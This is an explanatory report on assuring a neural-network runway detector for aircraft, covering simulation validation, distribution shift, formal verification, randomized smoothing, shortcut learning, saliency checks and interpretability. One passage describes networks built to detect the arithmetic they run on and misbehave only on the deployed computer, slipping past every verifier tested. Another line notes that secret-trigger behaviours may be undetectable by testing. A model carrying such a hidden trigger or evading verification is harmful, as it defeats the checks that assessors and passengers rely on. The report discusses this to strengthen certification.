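The developer has to show that the detector makes the same errors in simulation as in flight, because even when simulated images look realistic, the network may respond to details that people overlook. One way is to fly real approaches while an independent instrument records the aircraft's position, render the same views in the simulator with the same light and weather, and run the frozen network on both sets of images.

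As with the converted network, the developer must compare the results pair by pair, because the averages can match even when the failures differ. If the detector fails in haze in reality but over snow-covered fields in the simulator, a developer relying on simulated tests will work on the wrong problem. The paired flights also need to cover the conditions for which the developer wants credit, because agreement in clear weather doesn't show that the results will agree in haze. If the developer adjusted the simulator to match the flights, the final comparison needs new flights. The developer should repeat the comparison after retraining, since the new network may respond to different details.

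The number of flights is the main obstacle. The real failure rate can be no higher than the sum of two rates:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of real failures that the simulator misses

If the developer divides the limit of 1 in 1,000 equally between the two terms, each must be below 1 in 2,000. The developer can easily check the first term in simulation. Showing with 95% confidence that the second is below its limit takes about 5,990 paired approaches without a missed failure, twice as many approaches as it would take to test the detector directly in flight. With 300 such approaches, the developer can rule out only a rate above about 1 in 100.

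Comparing the size of the corner errors, rather than only success or failure, gives more information per flight. But to draw conclusions about rare large errors, the developer must assume how the differences between simulation and reality are distributed. RoMA's use of the bell curve has the same weakness. Simulated tests are strong evidence when they expose a failure that the developer can reproduce in flight, and they are useful for exploring combinations that are rare or dangerous to fly. They can't yet replace real approaches for estimating the overall failure rate.

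### How far accuracy falls on new images

The gap between simulation and flight is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used in development and the data encountered in use. Early benchmarks such as ImageNet-C measured it by applying standard kinds of damage to photographs at increasing strength.

Newer models still lose accuracy, though often not much on average. In Wan and Wang's tests, the better of the two Qwen models answered 75.6% of questions correctly with the original picture and wording, and 73.0% when both had changed. Other shifts lower accuracy more, without degrading the image. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) reports tests on composite photographs that combined objects with different backgrounds. On a new set of photographs, the hardest pairing lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points compared with random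 pairings. The worst random pairing was nearly as hard, so a developer might meet a shift of this size by chance. For the runway detector, the equivalent would be an airport whose surroundings differ from those in training, such as a runway on reclaimed land in the sea.

A high average can also hide errors on small variations of an easy task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current general-purpose models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter score, which credited a family only if the model answered all four questions correctly on each of four tries, the five averaged 86%,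 and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only about 60% of the time. The actual score is higher because failures cluster on particular questions, much as a runway detector's errors cluster at particular airports. But in most families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three variants correctly every time. Success on one image was therefore weak evidence that a model would succeed on a nearly identical one.

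Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning helped little with vision. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its consistency score by 42 percentage points in mathematics and symbol handling, but by only 3 in vision.

These scores don't estimate error rates in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. The models' answers also vary from one try to the next, whereas a frozen runway detector gives the same answer to the same image. About half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and only that half is relevant to the detector.

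The runway developer could use the same design by creating a family of variants for each test approach, with the aircraft a few metres to one side, the sun slightly lower or the grass a different colour. The detector would pass an approach only if it located the corners correctly in every variant. The variants would not add independent approaches to the 2,995, but they would show how many of the error-free results depended on the exact image tested.

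## What mathematical proofs about a network establish

A family of variants tests the detector only on images that someone thought to make. A mathematical proof can cover every image in a set, including the ones nobody has made. Developers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that for one image, no change within a defined set alters the network's answer. For a network f that sorts images into classes, an image x₀ and a limit ε on the change in each pixel value, the property is

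f(x) = f(x₀) for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel value i

Testing can't show that no small change to an image causes an error, because there are too many possible changes to test. A 224×224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, usually on a scale of 0 to 255. If each number can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same, the number of possible images has about 72,000 digits. RoMA only estimates how often such changes cause an error, whereas a proof shows that none does.

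Local robustness compares the network's answer with its own answer to the original image, which may be wrong. A detector that places the runway's corners on a nearby motorway is robust if it keeps them there however the image changes. Because each test image is labelled with measured corners, the runway developer can also try to prove that the reported corners stay within two pixels of the labels throughout the set. Any errors in the labels limit what this proof shows about the detector's accuracy.

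### Interval bounds on a network with two neurons

A small network, adapted from an illustration by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, is enough to show how a proof works. It has one input x, say a change in brightness, and two neurons of the common type called ReLU, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x)

Suppose the output is y = 1.5 − a − b, and the network reports a runway whenever y is positive. The original image has x = 0, so y is 1.5.

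Interval bounding calculates the range of possible values at each layer of the network in turn. If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, then a and b each lie between 0 and 0.5. The output y is lowest when a and b are both at their highest, so y is at least 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Since y is positive, the network reports a runway for every x in the range.

If x can vary between −1 and 1, then a and b can each reach 1, and the lower bound on y becomes −0.5. The proof fails, although the property is still true. The actual value of y never falls below 0.5, because a is positive only when x is positive and b only when x is negative, so they can't both be 1. The method tracks a range for each neuron but not how the neurons depend on each other. In a deep network, the ranges usually become looser from layer to layer until the final one is too wide to prove anything.

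Splitting the range in half fixes the proof. For x between −1 and 0, a is zero and b is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. The other half works the same way. Modern verifiers combine splitting with tighter bounds that track how each neuron depends on the input.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

An exact verifier continues until it finds either a proof or a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. One method treats every ReLU neuron as having two cases, on and off. Once the verifier chooses a case for each neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula that standard methods can check. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

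Reluplex avoids most of these combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by letting neurons' values temporarily violate the ReLU rule and then correcting them one by one. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when these corrections aren't enough. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every problem of this kind, so a verifier that finishes one network in seconds may need days for another of the same size.

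Reluplex's developers tested it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from RoMA's accuracy test. Each network has 300 neurons and outputs advice on whether an unmanned aircraft should turn. Earlier tools had verified networks with 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer. Reluplex proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

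These results are stronger than local robustness because they cover whole regions of flight conditions and specify the right answer in each. This is possible because the inputs are quantities such as speed and course, so an engineer can express "far away" as a range of numbers. Nobody can define "a picture of a runway" by giving a range for each pixel, for the same reason that nobody can fully specify a pedestrian, so proofs about vision networks usually start from individual images.

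### Vision networks in the 2026 competition

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

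The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in that track, but many of these involved small networks that don't process images. The table shows its results on seven vision tasks.

| Task | Parameters | Numbers per image | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
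| Full-size photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object detection (reduced YOLO) | Much smaller than the original | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor objects, tiny camera movements | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |

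The α,β-CROWN team proposed four of the seven tasks. For three of them, it removed images that a simple method could already verify, so the results are not success rates for typical images.

The VGG16 result contradicts Levy and Perl's statement that formal verification is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The permitted changes in that result ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. A network's size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, which also depends on the type of network, how it was trained and how large a change the proof must cover.

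The vision transformers are closer to the Stanford runway detector, which uses a vision transformer called DINOv2-S. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate them to each other. DINOv2-S has about 300 times as many parameters as the competition's transformers, which were designed to be shallow and narrow to help the verifiers. These small networks were right on only about 60% of ordinary test images. Even though the permitted change was only one step in 255, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved.

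Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this claim needs checking. The benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to catch. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere and solved only 49 of the 200 problems in the table's first row.

A network's accuracy can be a poor guide to its robustness. The most accurate of the three traffic-sign networks classified 96% of German signs correctly, but no tool proved any robustness property for any of the three, and α,β-CROWN disproved 36 of the 45 properties.

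Networks can be trained to make proofs about them easier. One benchmark tested such networks and reported certified accuracy, the share of test images on which a network is both right and provably robust. For small photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to two steps in 255, one network was right on 83.5% of 10,000 images and certified on 66.0%. A wider version was right on 85.4% but certified on only 60.3%. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of the wider network's images after 1,000 seconds each, and these attempts took over 16 days of computing time in total. If all of those images could be proved robust, the wider network's certified accuracy would be almost 75%.

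Certified accuracy is still measured on a sample of images. Each proof covers only one image and those close to it, so the developer needs the same statistics as for test approaches to draw conclusions about new images. Proving the property for each new image in flight isn't practical with such tools. Many of the competition's vision problems had a time limit of 100 seconds, and the aircraft flies from 6,000 to 280 metres in about 82 seconds.

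None of these tasks involves locating corners precisely. The YOLO property requires only that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. Bougacha and colleagues note that researchers have begun to verify networks that locate points, including some that are used to estimate an aircraft's position. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) concerns robustness proofs for such networks with joint specifications, which constrain several points together.

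For a runway, limiting the corner errors jointly would be more useful than limiting each one separately. Separate limits of two pixels allow all four corners to move two pixels to the right, which shifts the calculated position sideways. They also allow the left corners to move two pixels left and the right corners two pixels right, which makes a distant runway seven pixels wide appear eleven pixels wide and the aircraft seem much closer than it is.

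### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internal calculations, so it can be applied to networks of any size. The system adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and p is a lower bound, above one half, on the top class's probability under that noise. The most common answer then stays the same for every image within a distance

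R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in all their pixel values. When an image changes slightly, its cloud of noisy copies still largely overlaps the old cloud, so a class with a big majority can't lose it immediately. R is the distance at which the least favourable network could reduce that majority to one half.

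With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. For a 224×224 colour image with values scaled from 0 to 1, brightening every value by one step in 255 is a change of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. This change is barely visible, but it is larger than R, so the proof doesn't cover it, though the network may well classify the brighter image the same way. The proof does cover changing one colour value in one pixel from 0 to 1, because that is a distance of only 1.

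Running more copies helps only a little. If 688 noisy copies all give the same answer, the developer can claim p = 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. If 100,000 copies agree, R rises to about 1.9, which covers one step of brightness but not two. More noise would also increase R if p stayed the same, but a standard deviation of 0.5 is already half the range from black to white. With more noise, a distant runway less than ten pixels wide would be very hard to find, so p would fall.

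The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to the original network, so the aircraft would have to run the vote in flight. With 100 copies of each image and ten images a second, the network would run 1,000 times a second. A runway detector reports positions rather than classes, so it would need a version that takes the median of those positions instead of a vote.

### Brightness, haze and camera movement

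Sets that let every pixel change independently don't describe well what happens to a camera. If such a set is large enough to include a slightly rotated view, it also includes a vast number of images that no camera would take, and the network will probably fail on some of them. A better set has one variable for each physical cause of change, such as rotation.

Brightness is the simplest case. If the light adds the same amount b to every pixel value, the verifier can treat b as the network's only input and check a range of values for it instead of 150,528 separate changes. This works at least until some pixels reach full white.

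Haze needs a physical model. In a standard one,

observed colour = true colour × t + haze colour × (1 − t), with t = e^(−3d/V)

where d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. At the domain's minimum visibility of 8 kilometres, a runway 6 kilometres away keeps only about 11% of its contrast. A proof for all permitted haze would therefore have to cover the loss of almost nine tenths of the contrast. It would also apply only to uniform haze, and real haze is often patchy.

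*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometry of flat surfaces to model camera movement. For each pixel in the new view, a formula gives the matching point in the original image. As the camera turns, a pixel's value follows a curve, for example from black to white as the edge of a sign passes over it. The method samples this curve and fits straight lines above and below it. It then calculates how fast the curve can change, uses this to work out how far the curve could cross the lines between samples, and moves the lines outwards by that amount. A verifier checks the network for all pixel values between the lines.

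The researchers, from the aircraft company Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, tried this on a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, a distance an aircraft flying at 70 metres a second covers in less than a hundredth of a second. For rotations of one degree, they could certify only 1%.

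The classifier may still be correct on the other images. A proof can fail because the space between the lines contains images that no camera position would produce, or because the verifier runs out of time. The classifier's developers also had not trained it for robustness. But an assessor could give little credit for a proof that covers so few images. The competition's indoor-object task has a much higher success rate, 93 out of 100, but its camera movements are only about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

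The calculations are also slow. On a laptop, finding the pixel bounds took an average of 31 minutes for small photographs from a standard test collection, and for traffic signs the verification step alone averaged 89 minutes. Beyond 4,500 metres, the runway developer's domain allows 20 degrees of pitch, 60 of roll and 48 of yaw. Covering those angles in one-degree steps would require 57,600 combinations at a single position. At half an hour each, checking them for one runway in one kind of light would take more than three years.

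The geometric formula for camera rotation is exact for any scene, but the formula for a camera that changes position assumes a flat, unobstructed scene, so it doesn't describe hangars or trees beside the runway. Both kinds of movement bring in parts of the scene outside the original picture, which the method has to fill with invented pixels.

Another approach replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates the images. A competition task on aircraft taxiing joins such a generator to a controller, and the combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 problems in the task. Like the ACAS Xu proofs, these proofs cover ranges of physical positions, but they apply only to images the generator can produce. Tests in a simulator are similarly limited to the images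 the simulator can produce.

### Errors in verifiers and in the aircraft's arithmetic

A verifier is software and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools. The winning tool gave one, NeuralSAT gave 94 and an early prototype gave 955, partly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would help certification because an assessor could rely on a small checker instead of a large verifier.

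Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one on the aircraft, because verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1. A computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0, because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, but it gets 1 if it subtracts first. Processors that split a sum among many parallel units may add the terms in a different order each time.

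These differences are usually tiny and matter only when an output is close to its limit. But Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the type of arithmetic in use and change their answers accordingly. Such a network can behave perfectly in the exact model and misclassify most images on the target computer. All the verifiers they tested missed this. Training is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, but a malicious supplier could build one, which is a further concern for a developer who starts from someone else's parameters.

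One remedy is to verify the program that performs the calculation, which is the subject of *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). Another is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues think this could lead to proofs that hold for the deployed network. It could suit the runway detector, because developers often convert networks to 8-bit numbers for aircraft computers anyway. The developer would then have to prove the property for the converted network.

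## What remains unverified when a network's reasoning cannot be read

Engineers may prove that the runway detector's corners stay within two pixels when one image changes slightly, but the proof doesn't show how the network finds the runway. The network may follow the edges of the asphalt or rely partly on a service road alongside. Engineers settle such questions about ordinary software by reading the code. An assessor may be unable to do the same with a network, either because the developer withholds the parameters or because the assessor has them all but doesn't understand what they do together. Law can solve only the first problem, by giving assessors a right to see the parameters.

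Cima and colleagues point out that a frozen network can be explained completely, since anyone can follow its calculations from the pixels to the output. But that explanation is too long to be useful. Someone who read one of the Stanford detector's 21 million parameters every second without stopping would finish in about eight months and still not know how it finds a runway. EASA lists the limits of human comprehension among the main challenges for its guidance. Medical AI systems have been approved without this problem being solved. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes the reasoning of approved systems as opaque even to their developers.

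### Networks with the same score and different rules

A good test score alone doesn't show which rule a network has learned if many different networks can fit the test images equally well but behave differently on other images. Suppose one detector finds the runway by its edges and another relies partly on a nearby service road. If every test airport has a service road, the two detectors can get the same score, and the difference appears only at an airport without one.

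D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested both premises. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters, among other things. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary photographs, damaged versions of them, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings.

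| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

With these standard deviations, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about half a point apart on ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged ones. On ObjectNet the averages hardly differed, but two networks gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

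D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in networks intended for clinics. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values. Accuracy varied more between the networks on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from that camera type, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large (p = 0.007).

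*Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), a more recent study, compares a conventional network built for one task with an adapted version of DINOv2, the model on which the Stanford detector is also based. For breast images, the conventional network matched DINOv2 on data from the training source after training on only a fraction of the available images, but it still performed worse on data from another source after training on all of them. An assessor with scores only from the training source would have considered the two equally good.

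If the test approaches are a fair sample of those flown in use, the score estimates the failure rate in use regardless of which rule the network has learned. Completing 2,995 such approaches without a dangerous error supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, even for a detector that follows service roads. The rule matters when conditions in use differ from those in the test, and a developer can plan tests only for differences that someone has thought of.

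Repeating the training gives a developer an easy partial check. The team could train the runway detector ten times with different seeds and compare the predicted corners on unlabelled images from many airports. If the ten versions disagree, the training images don't determine which rule the detector learns. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all ten may have learned the same wrong rule.

### Shortcuts in medical images

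A shortcut is an easily available cue that predicts the right answer in the development data but is not what the developer meant the network to use. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examines networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks' developers had taken the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly.

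The researchers trained networks in the same way, with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and about 112,000 negative ones from a US hospital. These networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did badly on the first collection. Using simpler networks did not improve the results, and neither did using stricter labels that counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

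To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues changed parts of the images. X-rays carry small markers that show the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. Giving one negative image the marker from a positive image multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. These figures come from single examples, so they show that the networks used the cues but not how much they used them on average.

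Testing at a new hospital would have revealed the network's reliance on the markers but perhaps not on the shoulders, because patients' positions differed in a similar way in both collections. Some of the performance the network kept on the data from Spain may therefore also have come from shortcuts. Tests at airports the runway detector has never seen could miss a shortcut in the same way if those airports also have service roads.

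More recent evidence is mixed. In X-rays of collapsed lungs, a common shortcut is the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. A network that relies on drains detects patients who have already been diagnosed. Researchers measure performance with AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One earlier network scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap for a newer model, 0.840 to 0.812. They interpret patterns in the model's layers as signs of shortcuts, but the evidence is weak because three of the five "no drain" images they inspected did contain a drain.

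In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models that answer written questions about pictures, such as whether a scan shows a polyp. On images with a lesion, the models were right 83% to 89% of the time. When the researchers erased the lesion and filled the gap with matching tissue, the models still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of these images. No model reported a finding on a blank image, so the pictures did affect the answers, but often through something other than the lesion. Incomplete erasure probably isn't the main explanation, because the models still reported the finding 43% of the time on the 20 erasures that specialists accepted, out of 36 they checked.

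As a control, the researchers made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image, leaving the lesion intact. A model that only detects editing would change its answer in both cases. They also trained a small model on edited images. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and was still correct on 85% of the images that contained a lesion. But it did no better than the version it started from on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, where each pair showed the same patient with and without a polyp. At least for colonoscopy, training on edited images had mainly improved results on shortcut tests that use such images. An assessor should therefore ask whether the developer used the same kind of test during training.

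The runway developer could run a similar experiment by moving the runway 20 pixels to the right in the image and filling the gap with grass. The corners the network reports should also move 20 pixels. If they move only 12, the network is getting part of its answer from the surroundings. As a control, the developer would move an equally large patch of field, and the reported corners should stay where they were.

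These experiments can find only cues that somebody already suspects. Theory also shows that some hidden behaviours, such as a response to a secret trigger, can be impossible to find with any feasible amount of testing.

### The comparison with medicines and pilots

Regulators approve many products and people without a full account of how they work. Doctors have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for decades, although how lithium works is still uncertain. Regulators rely mainly on trials showing that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms. By the same reasoning, a network that does well in a large enough test deserves approval regardless of what rule it uses.

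This is a good reply for modest failure rates. A medicine's approval resembles an operational design domain, since it covers stated uses and groups of patients. But a trial with a few thousand patients will usually miss a side effect that harms 1 in 100,000. Regulators can accept that because the patients are ill and stand to benefit, and because doctors can report harm and stop the treatment. Passengers benefit much less from a new runway detector, and a bad landing may come without warning.

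There is also more reason to extend a trial's results to new patients than a detector's results to new airports. Scientists have long studied the biology that people share, so doctors have some idea which patients might respond differently. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the airports where a network will perform differently.

Human experts are a closer comparison. Cima and colleagues call the brain a "black box" except when a person follows a precise procedure. They say people still trust experts because training and checklists make much of the experts' work transparent, and because humans have long coped with unfamiliar situations or at least explained what they were thinking. These explanations aren't always accurate, but an examiner can ask follow-up questions.

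A flying examiner also has the same kind of eyes and brain as the candidate, which I think matters more than explanations.

Examiners can learn a lot about a new pilot from a few good landings, because they can assume that the candidate recognises runways in the usual human way. They cannot assume this when interpreting a network's test results. A network's mistake can also endanger more flights, because identical detectors on 500 aircraft would all misread the same unusual runway, whereas a pilot who misreads it endangers one flight.

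Cima and colleagues argue that learning assurance explains a network better than anyone can explain complex human decisions. They describe correct data and learning assurance as "a mathematical proof of the correctness of the system". That claim is too strong, because statistical guarantees can explain why the average error should be low in the conditions the developer sampled, but they don't identify the rule the network uses to produce its answers.

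### Heatmaps and the checks that some of them failed

The most popular way to look for that rule is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. One method covers one small area at a time with a plain rectangle and records how far the network's confidence falls. Others use calculus to estimate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Heatmaps have exposed real faults. In a well-known example, a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, and the heatmap highlighted the snow around the animal.

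A convincing heatmap can also have little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes replacing the trained parameters with random ones and drawing the map again. The reasoning is easiest to see with a simple function of two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The parameters w₁ and w₂ determine how much each input matters, so an explanation that stays the same when they change can't be describing this function. Similarly, a heatmap that looks the same for a trained network and one with random weights doesn't show what the trained network learned. Another check compares the trained network with one trained on shuffled labels.

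According to Cima and colleagues, the basic gradient method and the widely used Grad-CAM passed these checks. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive contributions to make the picture clearer, failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images and the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the checks. Failing is therefore a reason to doubt a method, but it is not conclusive. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same two checks to networks that locate objects, which is closer to the runway detector's task.

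Two heatmap methods can agree about a shortcut on some images and still give different impressions of the same network on others. An experiment in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a small marker to the corner of training images from one class. The resulting network is right on 98% of test images with the marker and only 63% without it. When the marker was present, the brightest point of the heatmap fell on it in 96% of images with a gradient method and in all of them with Grad-CAM. When the marker was absent, the brightest point still fell in that corner in 56% of images with the gradient method and 92% with Grad-CAM.

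The textbook could score the heatmaps because its author had planted the marker. Real detectors have no such answer key, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains, because labels show where an object is and not what evidence the network used. A heatmap centred on the runway may therefore be wrong, since the network may rely on the surroundings instead. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every region with a substantial influence on the output and no others. It cites earlier work in which several methods ranked features hardly better than chance, and other work in which invisible changes to an image altered its heatmap.

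Even a faithful heatmap shows only where the network's evidence is. A bright spot at the near left corner of the runway doesn't show whether the network follows the edge of the asphalt or the edge of the paint. Networks can also use cues that people can't interpret by looking at the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes classifiers for Alzheimer's disease that used such cues to a patient's sex and race in brain scans.

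It is better to use heatmaps to find possible problems and then test for them. DeGrave and colleagues did this when heatmaps led them to the X-ray markers, which they then swapped to see the effect. An assessor shouldn't give credit for heatmaps that merely look sensible.

### What the Stanford group found inside a runway detector

Another approach, mechanistic interpretability, is to search a network's internal numbers for recognisable features. This has had some success in finding shortcuts. For example, *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies a single component in chest X-ray networks that responds to text stamped in the corner of the image.

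In May 2026, Valentin and colleagues applied this approach to their runway detector. They accept that nobody can yet fully explain such a network. Instead, they propose that assurance should require, at minimum, that the network separates task-relevant features from incidental features of appearance and relies mostly on the relevant ones.

The runway detector divides a 224×224 image into 256 patches and produces 384 numbers for each patch. A small final stage uses these numbers to score every patch for each runway corner, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the patch positions. Because this stage is so small, most of the computation needed to find the runway must happen earlier, when the detector produces the numbers for each patch.

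Those numbers have no obvious individual meanings. The researchers assume that a feature such as a painted stripe corresponds to a pattern across all 384 of them. They used an algorithm called K-SVD to find a dictionary of 512 such patterns, called atoms, that can be combined to reproduce any patch:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂

Here z is the patch's list of numbers, each d is an atom, and each x is the strength of that atom in the patch. At most eight strengths can be nonzero. K-SVD alternates between choosing atoms for each patch and adjusting the atoms to improve the fit. The group fitted the dictionary to about 237,000 such lists from the 47,472 test images, and the dictionary accounted for more than 90% of their variation.

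To decide which atoms were relevant, the researchers compared how often each one was active across the four sources of their images. They reasoned that runway edges look much the same in all four, while textures and colours differ. For each atom, they measured the share of patches in which it was active in each source, then divided the standard deviation of the four shares by their mean. An atom active in 2.0%, 2.2%, 1.8% and 2.0% of patches scores about 0.1, and one active in 6%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 1% scores above 1. They called atoms below the median score "contentful" and those above it "stylistic".

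Finally, they estimated how much the detector relies on each atom:

reliance = response of the final stage to the atom × average strength of the atom

Contentful atoms accounted for 82% of the total. The group looked at the patches that most strongly activated a slightly curated selection of atoms. The contentful atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, and the stylistic atoms to rendering artefacts and textures.

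The pictures are encouraging, but the 82% is hard to interpret. Splitting at the median labels half of the atoms contentful whatever the network has learned, so even a network that used only shortcuts would have contentful atoms. For the reliance figure, 50% is not an obvious baseline either, because atoms that are active often count for more, and these may also tend to be the ones active in every source. An atom with the same strength in all 256 patches would raise every patch's score equally and leave the reported corners unchanged, yet the formula could give it a large reliance. Repeating the measurement with a randomly chosen final stage would show how much of the 82% comes from the method itself.

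An atom can also be stable across the four sources without being relevant. All four show real airports, so a service road beside a runway could appear in each, and an atom that responded to it would count as contentful. Valentin and colleagues similarly note that if all four sources have clear skies, the method can't identify clear sky as incidental. This is a real possibility because Bougacha and colleagues assumed optimal weather when they made the collection.

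Fitting the dictionary to the test images is a smaller problem, because K-SVD doesn't use the corner labels. But the study doesn't show whether the same atoms would describe images from new airports equally well. The developer could easily fit the dictionary to training images and keep the test images for checking it.

A more serious problem, which Valentin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the reliance figure didn't distinguish a better detector from a worse one. The detector that started from DINOv2-S had a median error of 1.9 pixels, while the same design trained from scratch had a median error of 3.2 pixels. Yet their reliance on contentful atoms was statistically indistinguishable, at 82% and 80% respectively. The less accurate network may be using the right features imprecisely, but then we need other evidence that the figure falls when a network uses the wrong ones. A test could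 train a detector with a known shortcut, like the textbook's planted marker, and check whether the reliance figure drops.

The figure also comes from a calculation about the network rather than an experiment on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a network can contain information without relying on it. In one pathology network, researchers reduced the AUROC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. An equivalent experiment on the runway detector would remove individual atoms and measure how far the corners move. The Stanford group leaves this for future work.

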